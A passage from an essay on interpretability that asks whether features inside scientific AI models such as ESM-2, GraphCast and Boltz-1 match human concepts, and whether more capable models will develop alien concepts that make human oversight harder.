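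Buckner adds that an unfamiliar feature may be an artefact, a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between the world and the method of processing. His example from mathematics is the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden step overshoots next to the step. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. Someone who didn't know its origin could use the overshoot to locate the step but would misjudge the step's height. GraphCast's features for particular mesh points are a simple case of an artefact.

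For features of unknown origin, Buckner recommends triangulation, in which researchers apply many methods to the same data and place more trust in features that recur. This would help, but results from protein models show its limits. Some Boltz-1 features that matched real biology disappeared when researchers retrained the dictionary, and different models can agree because they share the same blind spots.

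Buckner also considers protein folding, which philosophers of science long thought too complex for people to explain from the interactions of individual amino acids. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that networks predict folds from patterns that span the whole chain and that nobody could understand. The motif account describes ESM-2's contact predictions, which are one part of the problem, in less exotic terms. Other networks and other parts of ESM-2 may still use the kind of patterns he describes.

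### Sharing a label without sharing a boundary

Even the familiar features may also not be the concepts they seem to be. Hewitt and colleagues expect that careful inspection of any apparent overlap between human and machine concepts would reveal differences. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. They would give the neuron's category a new name, because calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it is the same as the human concept.

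Thresholds for a match vary widely between fields. Freiesleben criticises a study of image networks that counted a unit as a concept detector if its active region and the labelled region overlapped by more than 4 per cent of their combined area. Even the best examples shown reached only 30 per cent. An overlap *J* corresponds to an F1 score of 2*J*/(1 + *J*), so these figures equal F1 scores of about 0.08 and 0.46. Simon and Zou's F1 threshold of 0.5 was much stricter, although their lenient rule for domains offset much of the difference.

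A category is not alien just because its boundaries differ from ours. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour "grue", which Buckner defines as green before a certain time or blue after it. The category is easy to understand, even though nobody uses it. Simon and Zou's tyrosine recombinase feature, which is active at only two positions in a long domain, is also odd but easy to describe, as is GraphCast's apparent selectivity for well-developed cyclones. Most of the mismatches researchers have described are harmless in this way, partly because researchers can describe a mismatch only if they can understand it.

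A difference in boundaries between a feature and the human concept it is labeled with still matters for oversight, because a person who trusts the label will expect the feature to be active in cases where it is not. Boge's idea of a functional concept proxy applies here, meaning something that functions like a concept in some tasks but fails in others. Vafa and colleagues' transformer, which predicted orbits but not consistent forces, is one example, and Geneformer's pathway features, which reveal little about gene regulation, may be another. To find such failures, researchers have to test a feature outside the network's training task.

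Boge argues that failures of this kind usually show that a network lacks a concept, not that it has an alien one. He imagines a parrot that correctly calls a yellow ellipse round, then fails when the ellipse changes slightly in shape and shade. We would conclude that the parrot had learned to group certain sights together and have no reason to credit it with an alien idea of roundness. This is a good reason not to treat every strange error as evidence for the worry.

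It does not remove the worry, as Boge himself accepts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from his trainer. An "Actually Smart Hans" would be a network that succeeds because it has found a real and general pattern for which people have no concept. The network could rely on that pattern without having concepts in any demanding sense, and it would then have difficulty explaining the pattern to anyone.

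New words might help with both problems, but they would need testing. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught the language model Gemma an invented word that made it answer in a single sentence, then asked it for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", which no person would use to mean brevity. Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and in another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 to 4.

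The researchers discovered this by putting the suggested word back into the prompt and measuring its effect. Biologists could test names for protein features in a similar way, by constructing new sequences that fit the name and checking whether the feature activates.

### Whether concepts become alien in stronger models

All of this evidence comes from existing models, and concepts might become alien only in more capable ones. Evan Hubinger attributes a similar view to Chris Olah, an interpretability pioneer then at OpenAI, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), though he stresses that the account is his own interpretation. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. Concepts then become clearer as models approach roughly human performance.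 Beyond that point, the concepts remain crisp but become "quite alien".

If this is right, the findings in scientific models are what one would expect from models at this stage, and they sidestep the worry about more capable ones. Hewitt and colleagues similarly argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, since people do not yet know how to do what such systems can do.

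It is hard to say where scientific models would fall on Olah's curve. His example of improving clarity was InceptionV1, an image network that is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. People are very good at recognising images, but no unaided person can fill in hidden amino acids with anything like ESM-2's accuracy. GraphCast outperformed a leading conventional forecasting system on most measures when it appeared. If alien concepts became dominant as soon as a model outperformed people at its task, these models should already be full of them, yet they contain familiar concepts such as protein contacts and cyclones. A defender of the view could reply that the models should be compared with human science, including its computers and statistical methods, and that they are not so far ahead of that.

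Larger versions of ESM-2 match more known concepts than the smallest one, which is mildly reassuring, but the number of matches can rise while their importance falls. The following figures are again invented:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Features matched to a known concept | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Loss with the layer's information removed | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Loss with the named features only | 2.5 | 2.4 |
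| Normal loss | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Share of performance from named features | 80% | 50% |

The larger model has twice as many recognisable features, and they predict amino acids slightly better than the smaller model's do, but most of its improvement comes from unnamed features. If the share of performance that comes from recognisable features kept falling across several model sizes, and biologists could not learn the unnamed features from examples, that would be real support for Olah's prediction. If the share stayed high as the models kept improving, the capability objection would be much weaker.

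Hubinger doubts that interpretability has to decline at the end of the curve. He thinks the decline may result from assuming that the overseer is an unaided human, and that an overseer helped by AI systems might keep up. People's understanding would then depend on their tools, as it did when chemists used X-rays to find the helix. But the tools would have to be trustworthy, and Claude's descriptions of features in Boltz-1 were sometimes wrong even about biology that people already understood.
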